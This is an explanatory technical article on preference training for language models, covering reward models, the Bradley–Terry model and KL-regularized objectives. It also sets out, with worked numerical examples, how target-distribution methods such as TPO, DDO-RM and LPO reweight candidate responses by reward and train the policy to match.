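# Building a target distribution from reward model scores and training a language model to match it

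## Reward models, policies and the two steps of preference training

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a large amount of writing. At this point, it continues whatever passage it receives, whether or not the continuation helps anyone. Developers then put it through post-training, a series of stages that teach it to answer questions. One of these stages, preference training, makes the model more likely to give responses that people judge to be better. The training signal usually comes from a second network, the reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give each response a single score.

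Several procedures can use reward model scores to update a language model's weights. One of them takes a few candidate responses to a prompt, shifts the model's own probabilities over those candidates toward the higher-scored ones, and trains the model to match the shifted probabilities, which form the target distribution. Three versions of this procedure appeared in April and May 2026, in *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The idea of reweighting first and fitting afterwards is much older. Kaddour traces it to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997.

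### What a policy is

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, use the word policy for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model, and an action is a whole response. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers the prompt $x$ with the response $y$. The model produces a response token by token, a token being a word or part of one, so the probability of the whole is a product:

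$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a policy generates "Paris" as the first word with probability 0.8 and then ends the answer with probability 0.5, the one-word answer "Paris" has probability 0.4. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so training can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

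People often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an expert response themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. The prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form a preference pair.

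To get from such choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 is the strength of item 1 divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any number, the formula becomes

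$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, judges are equally likely to prefer either one. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

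Engineers usually build the reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. They then train it to make the observed choices likely by minimizing the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to go through the data only once, because further passes tend to overfit.

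The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways it fails. First, human preferences are sometimes cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no assignment of single scores can reproduce a cycle. Second, annotators differ. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the pooled comparisons come out even, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Distinguishing these two cases requires rankings of three or more responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out a third problem in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If one response always beats another, the model implies an infinite reward gap between them, because $\sigma$ reaches 1 only at infinity. Datasets commonly have only one label per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous.

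### Why only differences within a prompt count

Suppose someone adds 100 to the reward of every response to one particular prompt. Nothing happens to the predictions:

$$\sigma\big((r(x,y_1) + c) - (r(x,y_2) + c)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The constant $c$ can differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences, both for pairs and for rankings of many responses.

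So the training data do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. A reward of 5 for an answer about cooking and a reward of 3 for an answer about tax law do not show that the cooking answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that a reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons and cannot serve as an absolute measure. Some teams set the zero point by convention, shifting the rewards so that they average zero for each prompt.

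Comparisons also constrain the size of the gap between two rewards, since doubling all rewards turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%. How well they constrain it depends on coverage. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons determine the scores, up to one shared constant, only when they link all the items together. A reward model for language has to score responses that no labeller ever compared, so it relies on features that those responses share with the ones in its training data. Differences within a prompt are therefore the only meaningful output of the reward model, and they should be trusted only where the training data included similar comparisons.

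### Keeping the policy close to where it started

The obvious use of a reward model would be to push the policy toward whatever scores highest. But the reward model is accurate only on responses somewhat like those it learned from, and a policy that moves far away from them can collect high scores for bad text. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving. For that one needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

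$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters because the divergence is an average over the first one. If a target splits its probability evenly between two good answers and a policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the forward KL, which puts the target first, is 1.61, and the reverse KL, which puts the policy first, is 0.64. As the policy's probability for the second answer approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL never exceeds 0.69. According to Lambert, minimizing the forward KL tends to make a policy cover everything the target contains, while minimizing the reverse KL lets it settle on one good region and ignore the rest.

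With this measure in hand, the standard objective of preference training is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy to responses that the reward model can score reliably and preserves variety in the responses, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

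This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then normalized. If only two responses existed, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 2, their new probabilities would be 0.35 and 0.65 at $\beta = 1$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and changes them to 0.07 and 0.93.

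The comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant $c$, which also has no effect on the optimal policy. Adding $c$ multiplies every term by $e^{c/\beta}$, and this factor cancels because $Z(x)$ is multiplied by it too.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that this objective has no proper statistical justification. The penalty for moving away from the reference model should fade as preference data accumulate, but when $\beta$ is zero, the solution puts all its probability on the top-scored response, which makes a poor language model. When $\beta$ is above zero, the penalty keeps the policy from fully following the data, however much there is. The paper instead starts from an ideal language model whose probabilities generate the preferences, and derives a similar objective with an added entropy term, which rewards spreading probability across responses. The objection is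 strongest when $\pi^*$ is treated as the end goal of training. It matters less when the formula is used for a single limited step, with $\beta$ setting the step size.

### The sum that nobody can compute

Probabilities under $\pi^*$ are hard to compute because the normalizer $Z(x)$, which makes them sum to one, is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each term in the sum requires a probability from the reference policy and a score from the reward model.

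$Z(x)$ can be estimated by sampling. It is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses drawn from the reference policy, so one can draw several and take the mean, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) observes for a closely related quantity. The estimate can be poor when good responses are rare. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and others 0, the reference policy is right once in a thousand attempts, and $\beta = 0.1$. The true $Z(x)$ is about 23, but eight samples will almost certainly include no correct answer, and the estimate will then be 1. Even an exact value would only let the developer calculate the ideal probability of a given response. The developer still needs a network that generates responses with those probabilities, and *Beyond RLHF* notes that sampling from a distribution of this exponential form is in general intractable.

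Methods differ in how they deal with the difficulty of computing $Z(x)$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels within each preference pair. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO never compute it and adjust the model's weights according to the rewards of sampled responses. The target-distribution methods restrict the sum to a finite set of $K$ responses, which, as Qu and colleagues stress, makes it possible to compute exactly.

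### Softmax, cross-entropy and distillation

Working with a finite set calls for a way to turn a list of scores into probabilities. The softmax function does this by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts the scores 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The Bradley–Terry formula is a softmax over two rewards.

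One also needs a loss that measures how badly the policy's probabilities $p$ reproduce a wanted distribution $q$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy:

$$H(q, p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

For $q = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $p = (0.5, 0.5)$, the cross-entropy is 0.69, the sum of $H(q)$, the entropy or inherent spread of $q$, at 0.61 and the forward KL divergence at 0.08. Training leaves $q$ fixed, so only the divergence can shrink, and minimizing cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the forward KL.

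Training a network in this way to reproduce a given distribution is called distillation. In the classic case, a large "teacher" network assigns a photograph the probabilities 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "lynx" and 0.1 for "dog", and a smaller "student" learns to output those three numbers instead of just the label "cat". The word is often used more loosely for training on a stronger model's text. The target-distribution methods are distillation in the strict sense, but their teacher is a short list of probabilities, one per candidate, rather than a stronger model. Fisch and colleagues use the term in a third sense, for training a policy so that its log-probabilities, measured against the reference policy, reproduce the reward model's score differences between pairs of responses.

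Distillation over whole responses requires the same enormous sum as $Z(x)$. Lambert recounts that in 2016 Kim and Rush, who wanted a student to match a teacher's distribution over complete sentences, avoided this sum by replacing the distribution with a single high-probability sentence. A candidate set discards less, because it keeps several responses and their relative weights.

### Learning a reward, then using it

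Zhang and colleagues divide preference training into two logically distinct steps, inferring rewards from preference data and using those rewards to improve the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach behind the original ChatGPT, performs the steps separately, while DPO merges them.

Keeping the reward model and the policy separate requires an extra network but has practical advantages. A reward model can score responses that no human has seen, including those the policy writes halfway through training. Fisch and colleagues add that when the responses are fixed in advance, the reward model can score them all once, in parallel, and much faster than a language model could generate them. In the DDO-RM paper, Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work by Shi and colleagues to argue that learning the reward first can require less data when the reward is a simpler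 object than the policy it implies. The same theory counts against learning the reward first if the reward model has the wrong form, and Zhang and colleagues use it as motivation without claiming that it proves their method better.

The second step does not depend on where the scores come from. Kaddour's language-model experiments and those of Qu and colleagues use automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of a learned reward model. Kaddour also splits the second step into deciding which responses should gain probability and deciding how to change the weights to achieve this. Ordinary policy-gradient methods do both in a single update, whose actual effect depends on the learning rate and other optimizer settings.

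The target-distribution method first builds a target from reward model scores, then trains the policy to match it. For each prompt, it collects a few candidate responses, often sampled from the policy itself, and scores them with the reward model. It computes the policy's current probability for each candidate and rescales these probabilities to sum to one over the set. It then multiplies each by a factor that grows with the candidate's reward and rescales again to get the target. Holding the target fixed, it adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the target and the policy's probabilities over the candidates before moving on to the next prompt.

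## How a policy's probabilities over a few candidate responses are defined

Each of the $K$ candidate responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to a prompt has a score $s_i$ computed from the policy. A softmax over these scores gives the candidate distribution, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(s)$.

TPO, DDO-RM and LPO each use a different score. When responses are long, the choice of score can determine whether the policy learns anything from a candidate set.

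### Three candidate scores

Kaddour uses the log-probability of the whole response, which for a language model is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

With this score, $p_i$ equals the policy's probability of $y_i$ divided by the total probability of the $K$ candidates. If the candidates are all different, $p_i$ is the probability that the policy writes $y_i$, given that it writes one of them.

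Zhang, Zuo and Wang (2026), in *DDO-RM for LLM Preference Optimization*, divide the sum by the number of tokens and then by a temperature $\tau$:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\tau\,|y_i|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between candidates. For responses of 100 tokens, setting $\tau = 1/100$ gives the summed score again. The choice of $\tau$ therefore matters a good deal, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the value they used.

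The third score compares the current policy with the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, the copy of the model that generated the samples. Qu and colleagues take the log of the ratio between the two:

$$s_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_b(y_i \mid x)}$$

Immediately after sampling, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_b$ are the same model, so every score is zero and every candidate has $p_i = 1/K$, however likely it was. As the weights change, a candidate's share grows if its probability rises more than those of the others.

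A uniform start preserves the policy's preferences when the samples are fresh, because likely responses already turn up more often in the sample. Suppose a policy gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1, and ten samples contain nine copies of A and one of B. Equal weights give A a total of 0.9, matching the policy. Weighting each copy by its probability gives A a total of 0.99, because the policy's preference then counts twice. Qu and colleagues describe their normalization as a form of self-normalized importance sampling, a standard way to estimate averages under one distribution from samples of another. The summed score is the natural choice when the candidate set lists every possible action exactly once, as in some of Kaddour's small tests.

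### When the better response is the less likely one

Suppose two 100-token responses have summed log-probabilities of −80 and −100, and the second is better. Their per-token averages are −0.8 and −1.0, so a typical token has a probability of about 45% in the first response and 37% in the second. This modest difference adds up to 20 nats (units of natural log-probability) over 100 tokens, which makes the first response about 485 million times as likely as the second.

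Give the better response a standardized reward of +1 and the other −1, with a tilt strength of 1. The target then multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by $e^2$, or about 7.4. What this achieves depends on the odds it starts from:

| Candidate score | Starting probability of the better response | Its target probability | Change in the gap between total log-probabilities needed to reach the target |
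|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.000000002 | 0.000000015 | 2 nats |
| Average, with $\tau = 1$ | 0.45 | 0.86 | 200 nats |
| Log-ratio of whole-response probabilities | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2 nats |
| Log-ratio averaged over tokens | 0.50 | 0.88 | 200 nats |

The training loss pulls on each candidate's score in proportion to the difference between its target probability and its current one. With summed scores, that difference is about 0.000000013 in this example, so training barely changes the policy. With whole-response log-ratios, it is 0.38, roughly 29 million times as large. In both cases, the policy matches the target when the better response trails the other by 18 nats instead of 20.

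If the more likely response were the better one, the policy would still not learn much from summed scores, because that response already holds practically all the probability in the candidate set. A larger set with automatic pass-or-fail rewards does not solve the problem with summed scores. If one of 16 samples is correct, standardization puts its reward 4.1 above the others, which multiplies its odds by about 62, not enough to offset a factor of 485 million.

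A policy often gives the better response a lower probability than the worse one. Zhang and colleagues compared the average log-probabilities that a small language model gave to the two responses in held-out preference pairs. The preferred response did not have the higher average in 48% of pairs after training with DPO and in 44% after training with DDO-RM.

### What averaging does to long responses

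Summing token log-probabilities penalizes longer responses. If two responses both average −0.5 per token, but one has 20 tokens and the other has 200, their sums are −10 and −100, and the longer one's share of the candidate distribution is effectively zero. Using the average instead of the sum gives both responses the same score.

But the average per-token log-probability is not the log-probability of anything the model might write, and it is also affected by length. Padding a response can raise its average while making the response less likely. If a 100-token response averages −1.0 and we append 100 tokens of boilerplate, each with a log-probability of −0.01, the total falls from −100 to −101, while the average rises from −1.0 to about −0.5.

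Averaging also magnifies the changes needed to match the target. Raising the average log-probability of a 100-token response by 1 nat raises its total by 100 nats, which multiplies its probability by about $10^{43}$. In the two-response example, the average-based target puts the better response 1.8 nats per token above the worse one. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so even if the policy became certain of the better response, the worse one would have to fall to −1.8 per token or lower, a total of −180 or lower. If the better response's probability stayed the same, the worse one's total log-probability would have to drop from −80 to −280.

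A real update stops long before that, partly because averaging divides each response's gradient (how its score changes with the weights) by the response's length. When two responses have the same gap between target and current probability, each token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the correction that a token in a 100-token response gets, so long bad responses are corrected less per token than short ones. With averaging, the target is distant and the steps toward it are small, so the learning rate and number of steps largely determine how far the policy moves.

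### What the language-model experiments compute

According to Kaddour's appendix, the language-model runs minimize the same cross-entropy as the smaller experiments. The appendix doesn't mention dividing by length, which, taken literally, means the runs used summed scores over 16 samples per prompt. The public code doesn't settle this, because the README of Kaddour's repository lists experiments on simple choice problems, handwritten digits and small transformers, but none on large language models.

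Summed scores cause little trouble in those small experiments. An untrained transformer that generates ten tokens from a two-token vocabulary gives each sequence a probability of roughly 1 in 1,024, so all the scores start close together. In other tests the candidates are single tokens, so length has no effect. Worked answers to mathematics problems are much longer, so the 20-nat problem would probably appear there.

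Kaddour's language models still learned. Most of the signal may have come from prompts whose most likely samples happened to have similar probabilities and different rewards. The runs used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients according to their recent size, so the steps did not necessarily shrink just because many prompts contributed almost nothing. The code may also normalize the scores in a way the paper doesn't describe.

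The uncertainty is smaller for LPO. Qu and colleagues draw eight samples per prompt and make two gradient updates on each batch. At the first update, every candidate has a probability of 1/8 whether the log-ratio is a total or an average, so the definition affects the candidate distribution only at the second. The main text defines the log-probability of a response as an average over tokens, which makes the log-ratio an average too, while a proof in the appendix treats it as the log of the plain ratio of two response probabilities.

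A related method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), illustrates how much averaging over tokens matters. GSPO uses a length-normalized ratio, and the settings for it in the *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's widely used training library, clip that ratio at 0.9997 and 1.0004. Suppose two 1,000-token responses reach opposite limits. Their total log-probabilities have then changed by about −0.3 and +0.4. Whole-response log-ratios would move the second candidate's probability from 0.50 to 0.67, but averaged log-ratios would move it only to 0.5002. If LPO averages its ratios and its updates are of similar size, the candidate distribution never gets near a target such as 0.88, and the target only sets the direction of the update.

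The implementation of LPO also limits each token separately by clipping the ratio between its current and original probability to the range 0.8 to 1.2. A token outside that range stops contributing to the gradient. This still allows a large change over a whole response, since the log-probability of a 100-token response could rise by 18 nats before all its tokens reached the upper bound.

### A small change over the candidates can be a large change in the policy

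The KL divergence between two candidate distributions is easy to compute, so it is tempting to use it as a measure of how far an update has moved the policy. It measures only part of the movement. Let $C$ be a set of distinct candidates, $\pi(C)$ their total probability, and let primes mark quantities after the update. With summed scores, the divergence between the full policies splits exactly into three terms:

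$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{kl}\big(\pi'(C) \,\|\, \pi(C)\big) + \pi'(C)\,\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) + \big(1-\pi'(C)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'_{\text{rest}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rest}})$$

The first term measures how much probability has moved into or out of the candidate set, where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The second term measures movement among the candidates, and the third measures movement among all other responses. Only the second term involves the candidate distribution, and it is weighted by the total probability of the candidates. In the two-response example, that weight starts at about $10^{-35}$.

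An update could lower the log-probability of both responses by 50 nats, moving their probability to unsampled text, without changing $p$. The same is true when $p$ is computed from whole-response log-ratios, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a softmax.

Averaged scores can hide large changes even in the probabilities of the candidates. Suppose training raises the probability of the better response until the policy writes it half the time, while the other response's log-probability stays at −80. The better response's average rises from −1.0 to about −0.007, and its share of the candidate distribution rises from 0.45 to 0.69. The KL divergence of the new candidate distribution from the old one is only 0.12. The KL divergence between the full policies is at least 49, because the better response's probability has risen from $e^{-100}$ to one half.

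The improvement guarantee that Qu and colleagues prove for LPO is also limited to the candidate set. If the policy matches its target closely enough, the average reward over the candidates, weighted by $p$, goes up. The theorem does not cover the responses the policy generates next. A separate result shows that repeated exact updates over all possible responses would converge on the highest reward, but LPO's targets cover only the candidates.

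Something other than the target therefore has to limit how far the full policy moves. Small learning rates and frequent resampling help. For the runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Kaddour also used a weak KL penalty and trained only a small set of added weights. Qu and colleagues turned off the KL penalty and relied on clipping the token ratios.

### Where the candidates come from

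A developer can take the candidates from an existing dataset or sample new ones from the policy. Zhang and colleagues use an existing dataset. Each candidate set holds the preferred and rejected responses from one preference pair, so $K = 2$ and the candidates never change. Fixed responses don't have to be generated during training, and they can include better answers than the current policy would write. Because such answers may also be very unlikely under the policy, and summed scores fail in that case, an averaged score suits this setting better.

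Log-ratio scores are hard to use with fixed data because they require the probability that the original generator assigned to each response, which is unavailable for responses written by people or by an unknown model. Storing samples from earlier versions of the policy avoids this problem, but Qu and colleagues warn that old samples can produce extreme ratios, which concentrate the candidate distribution on very few responses. For example, if the policy's log-probabilities have drifted by 0.1 nats per token, upward on one 100-token response and downward on another, the whole-response log-ratios differ by 20 nats, and the candidate distribution is as lopsided as it was with summed scores.

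Fresh sampling keeps the ratios near one but requires $K$ new responses for every prompt. It also limits the candidates to what the policy already produces. As Kaddour acknowledges, TPO can only redistribute probability over the candidates it is given. If the policy were a table with one adjustable number per response, the loss would raise the numbers for some candidates, lower those for others by the same total amount, and leave the numbers for all other responses unchanged. In a neural network, responses share weights, so raising the probability of one correct solution may also raise that of similar solutions. This effect depends on how the network generalizes, and the target does not control it. If all the candidates are bad but their scores differ, the policy still learns to favour the higher-scoring ones.

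When all the candidates are equally bad, their rewards are equal, so the target equals the current distribution and the first update on them does nothing. In one of Kaddour's tests, this happened whenever a set of candidates contained no correct answer. An untrained model had to write eight binary tokens correctly, which it did about once in 256 attempts. With 32 samples per prompt, one would expect 88% of the sets to contain no correct answer, and Kaddour observed roughly 90%. Drawing 64 samples would still leave 78% of the sets without a correct answer at the start of training.

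Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse the advantage of fresh samples mathematically in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They study DPO rather than target-distribution methods, and assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a simple class of policies. Their central quantity, coverage, is a number $C$ that is larger when the sampled responses are less representative of the kinds of variation in the ideal policy's responses. In the worst case, a learner restricted to samples from the initial policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ preference pairs to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. A learner that draws a large enough new batch after each update needs only about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$, because each update brings the policy closer to the ideal one and makes its next samples more informative. For an error of 0.01, the factor multiplying $C$ is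 10,000 for the first learner and about 5 for the second.

The proof does not transfer directly to TPO or LPO, but the mechanism it describes, that better policies produce more useful samples, does not depend on DPO's loss. Fresh sampling is one way to get good coverage, and a design computed before training is another. Kim and colleagues construct a sampling scheme from such a design and show that it converges in two rounds without depending on $C$. Sampling from the policy alone lacks this guarantee, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any learner starting from the initial policy, with or without fresh samples, can need roughly $C$ samples to find a high-reward policy. The worst case in those proofs is a policy so skewed that it is unlikely to produce the best response even once.

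## How reward scores turn those probabilities into a target distribution

The candidate distribution $p$ reflects the policy's current preferences among the $K$ responses, and the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ reflect the reward model's. The target distribution $q$ is a compromise between the two. It solves the standard objective of preference training on a small scale, with the candidate set in place of all possible responses, $p$ in place of the reference policy and $1/\kappa$ in place of $\beta$:

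$$q = \arg\max_{u} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i r_i - \frac{1}{\kappa}\, \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

Here $u$ ranges over all probability distributions over the candidates. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from $p$. The tilt strength $\kappa$ sets their relative weight. At $\kappa = 0.5$, a change in $u$ that adds 1 nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 2.

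### Deriving the formula

Because the probabilities must sum to one, we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $u_i$ to zero:

$$r_i - \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\log \frac{u_i}{p_i} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\log(u_i/p_i) = \kappa r_i - 1 - \kappa\lambda$. The last two terms are the same for every candidate, so after exponentiating they become a common factor, whose value follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

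$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\kappa r_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\, e^{\kappa r_j}$$

The exponentials are positive, so no probability is negative. The KL divergence is strictly convex in $u$, so this solution is the objective's only maximum. Zhang et al., Kaddour, and Qu et al. prove this result, writing $\kappa$ as $\eta/\tau$, $1/\eta$, and $1/\tau$ respectively. In DDO-RM, $\tau$ is also the temperature used to compute $p$, so lowering it both sharpens the starting distribution and strengthens the tilt.

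The formula is easiest to read as a rule about odds:

$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{\kappa (r_i - r_j)}$$

A reward advantage of 1 multiplies a candidate's odds against another by $e^{\kappa}$, whatever the odds were before. Only reward differences matter, so subtracting the mean reward from every score leaves the target unchanged.

### Three candidates worked through

Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C the candidate probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reward model gives them the scores 1, 2 and 4. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the calculation runs as follows:

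| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate probability $p_i$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward $r_i$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Factor $e^{0.5 r_i}$ | 1.649 | 2.718 | 7.389 | |
| Product $p_i e^{0.5 r_i}$ | 0.824 | 0.815 | 1.478 | 3.118 |
| Target $q_i$ | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.474 | 1 |

The expected reward rises from 1.9 under $p$ to 2.68 under $q$. The divergence of $q$ from $p$ is 0.205 nats, and the objective subtracts 2 per nat, so $q$ scores 2.27. Staying at $p$ would score 1.9. Putting all the probability on C would give an expected reward of 4, but the divergence would be 1.61 nats, so the score would be only 0.78.

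B loses probability even though its reward of 2 is above the policy's average of 1.9. A candidate gains probability only if its factor $e^{\kappa r_i}$ exceeds the sum $Z$, that is, if its reward exceeds $\frac{1}{\kappa}\log Z$. In this example the threshold is 2.27 because C's large factor increases $Z$.

The same three candidates produce very different targets as $\kappa$ changes:

| $\kappa$ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
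|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.301 | 0.245 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.474 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.153 | 0.753 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.967 | 3.93 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 4.00 |

The target approaches $p$ as $\kappa$ approaches zero, and all the probability goes to the top-scored response as $\kappa$ grows without limit. Responses tied for the top share it in proportion to their probabilities in $p$. The expected reward increases with $\kappa$ at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards under the current target. The variance under $p$ is 1.29 here, so raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.1 should add about 0.13 to the expected reward, close to the 0.14 in the table.

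### How much reward the target guarantees

The gain in expected reward has an exact formula. From the definition of the target, $\log(q_i/p_i) = \kappa r_i - \log Z$. Averaging both sides under $q$, then under $p$, and subtracting the second result from the first gives

$$\sum_i q_i r_i - \sum_i p_i r_i = \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\Big]$$

In the worked example, the two divergences are 0.205 and 0.187. Their sum, divided by 0.5, is 0.784, which is the rise in expected reward from 1.9 to 2.68. The right-hand side is positive whenever $q$ differs from $p$, so the target then has a higher expected reward than $p$.

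A trained network reaches the target only approximately. Qu and colleagues account for this in their improvement bound for LPO. They assume that no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, and that the new candidate distribution $p'$ ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the target in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Then

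$$\sum_i p'_i r_i \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i r_i + \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\Big] - 2 R_{\max}\, \varepsilon$$

The worked example has $R_{\max} = 4$, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.098. The starting distribution is 0.274 away from the target, so training has to cover almost two thirds of that distance before the guarantee applies. The condition is this strict partly because of the arbitrary choice of where zero lies on the reward scale. Subtracting 2.5 from every reward leaves the target unchanged but reduces $R_{\max}$ to 1.5, which raises the limit on $\varepsilon$ to 0.261.

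The guarantee still does not cover updates that move only a small part of the distance, because $\varepsilon$ then stays close to 0.274. The expected reward may rise anyway, and would rise from the first step if the candidate distribution moved in a straight line from $p$ to $q$. But a network's distribution does not have to move in a straight line, and the theorem does not rule out a fall in expected reward for short steps.

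### Choosing the tilt strength when reward units are arbitrary

Setting $\kappa = 0.5$ may suit one reward model but not another. If a second model gives the same three responses scores of 100, 200 and 400, the target puts almost all the probability on C. Kaddour makes the same point with the scores (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100). With equal starting probabilities and $\kappa = 1$, the top response's target probability is 0.67 for the first set and within about $10^{-44}$ of 1 for the second.

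TPO avoids this dependence on units by standardizing the rewards. It subtracts the mean reward $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ across the candidate set:

$$u_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

If all the rewards are equal, the formula would divide by zero, so TPO sets every $u_i$ to zero and the target equals $p$. After standardization, both of Kaddour's score sets become (1.22, 0, −1.22), so the top response in each gets a target probability of 0.72.

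For the rewards 1, 2 and 4, the mean is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so the standardized rewards are −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Starting again from $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ with $\kappa = 1$, the target is (0.148, 0.198, 0.655), and its expected reward is 3.16. This target shifts more probability toward high rewards than the first one did, because dividing by 1.25 is the same as using the raw rewards with $\kappa = 0.80$. If the starting distribution is uniform, as it is for LPO immediately after sampling, the same standardized rewards give (0.070, 0.156, 0.774).

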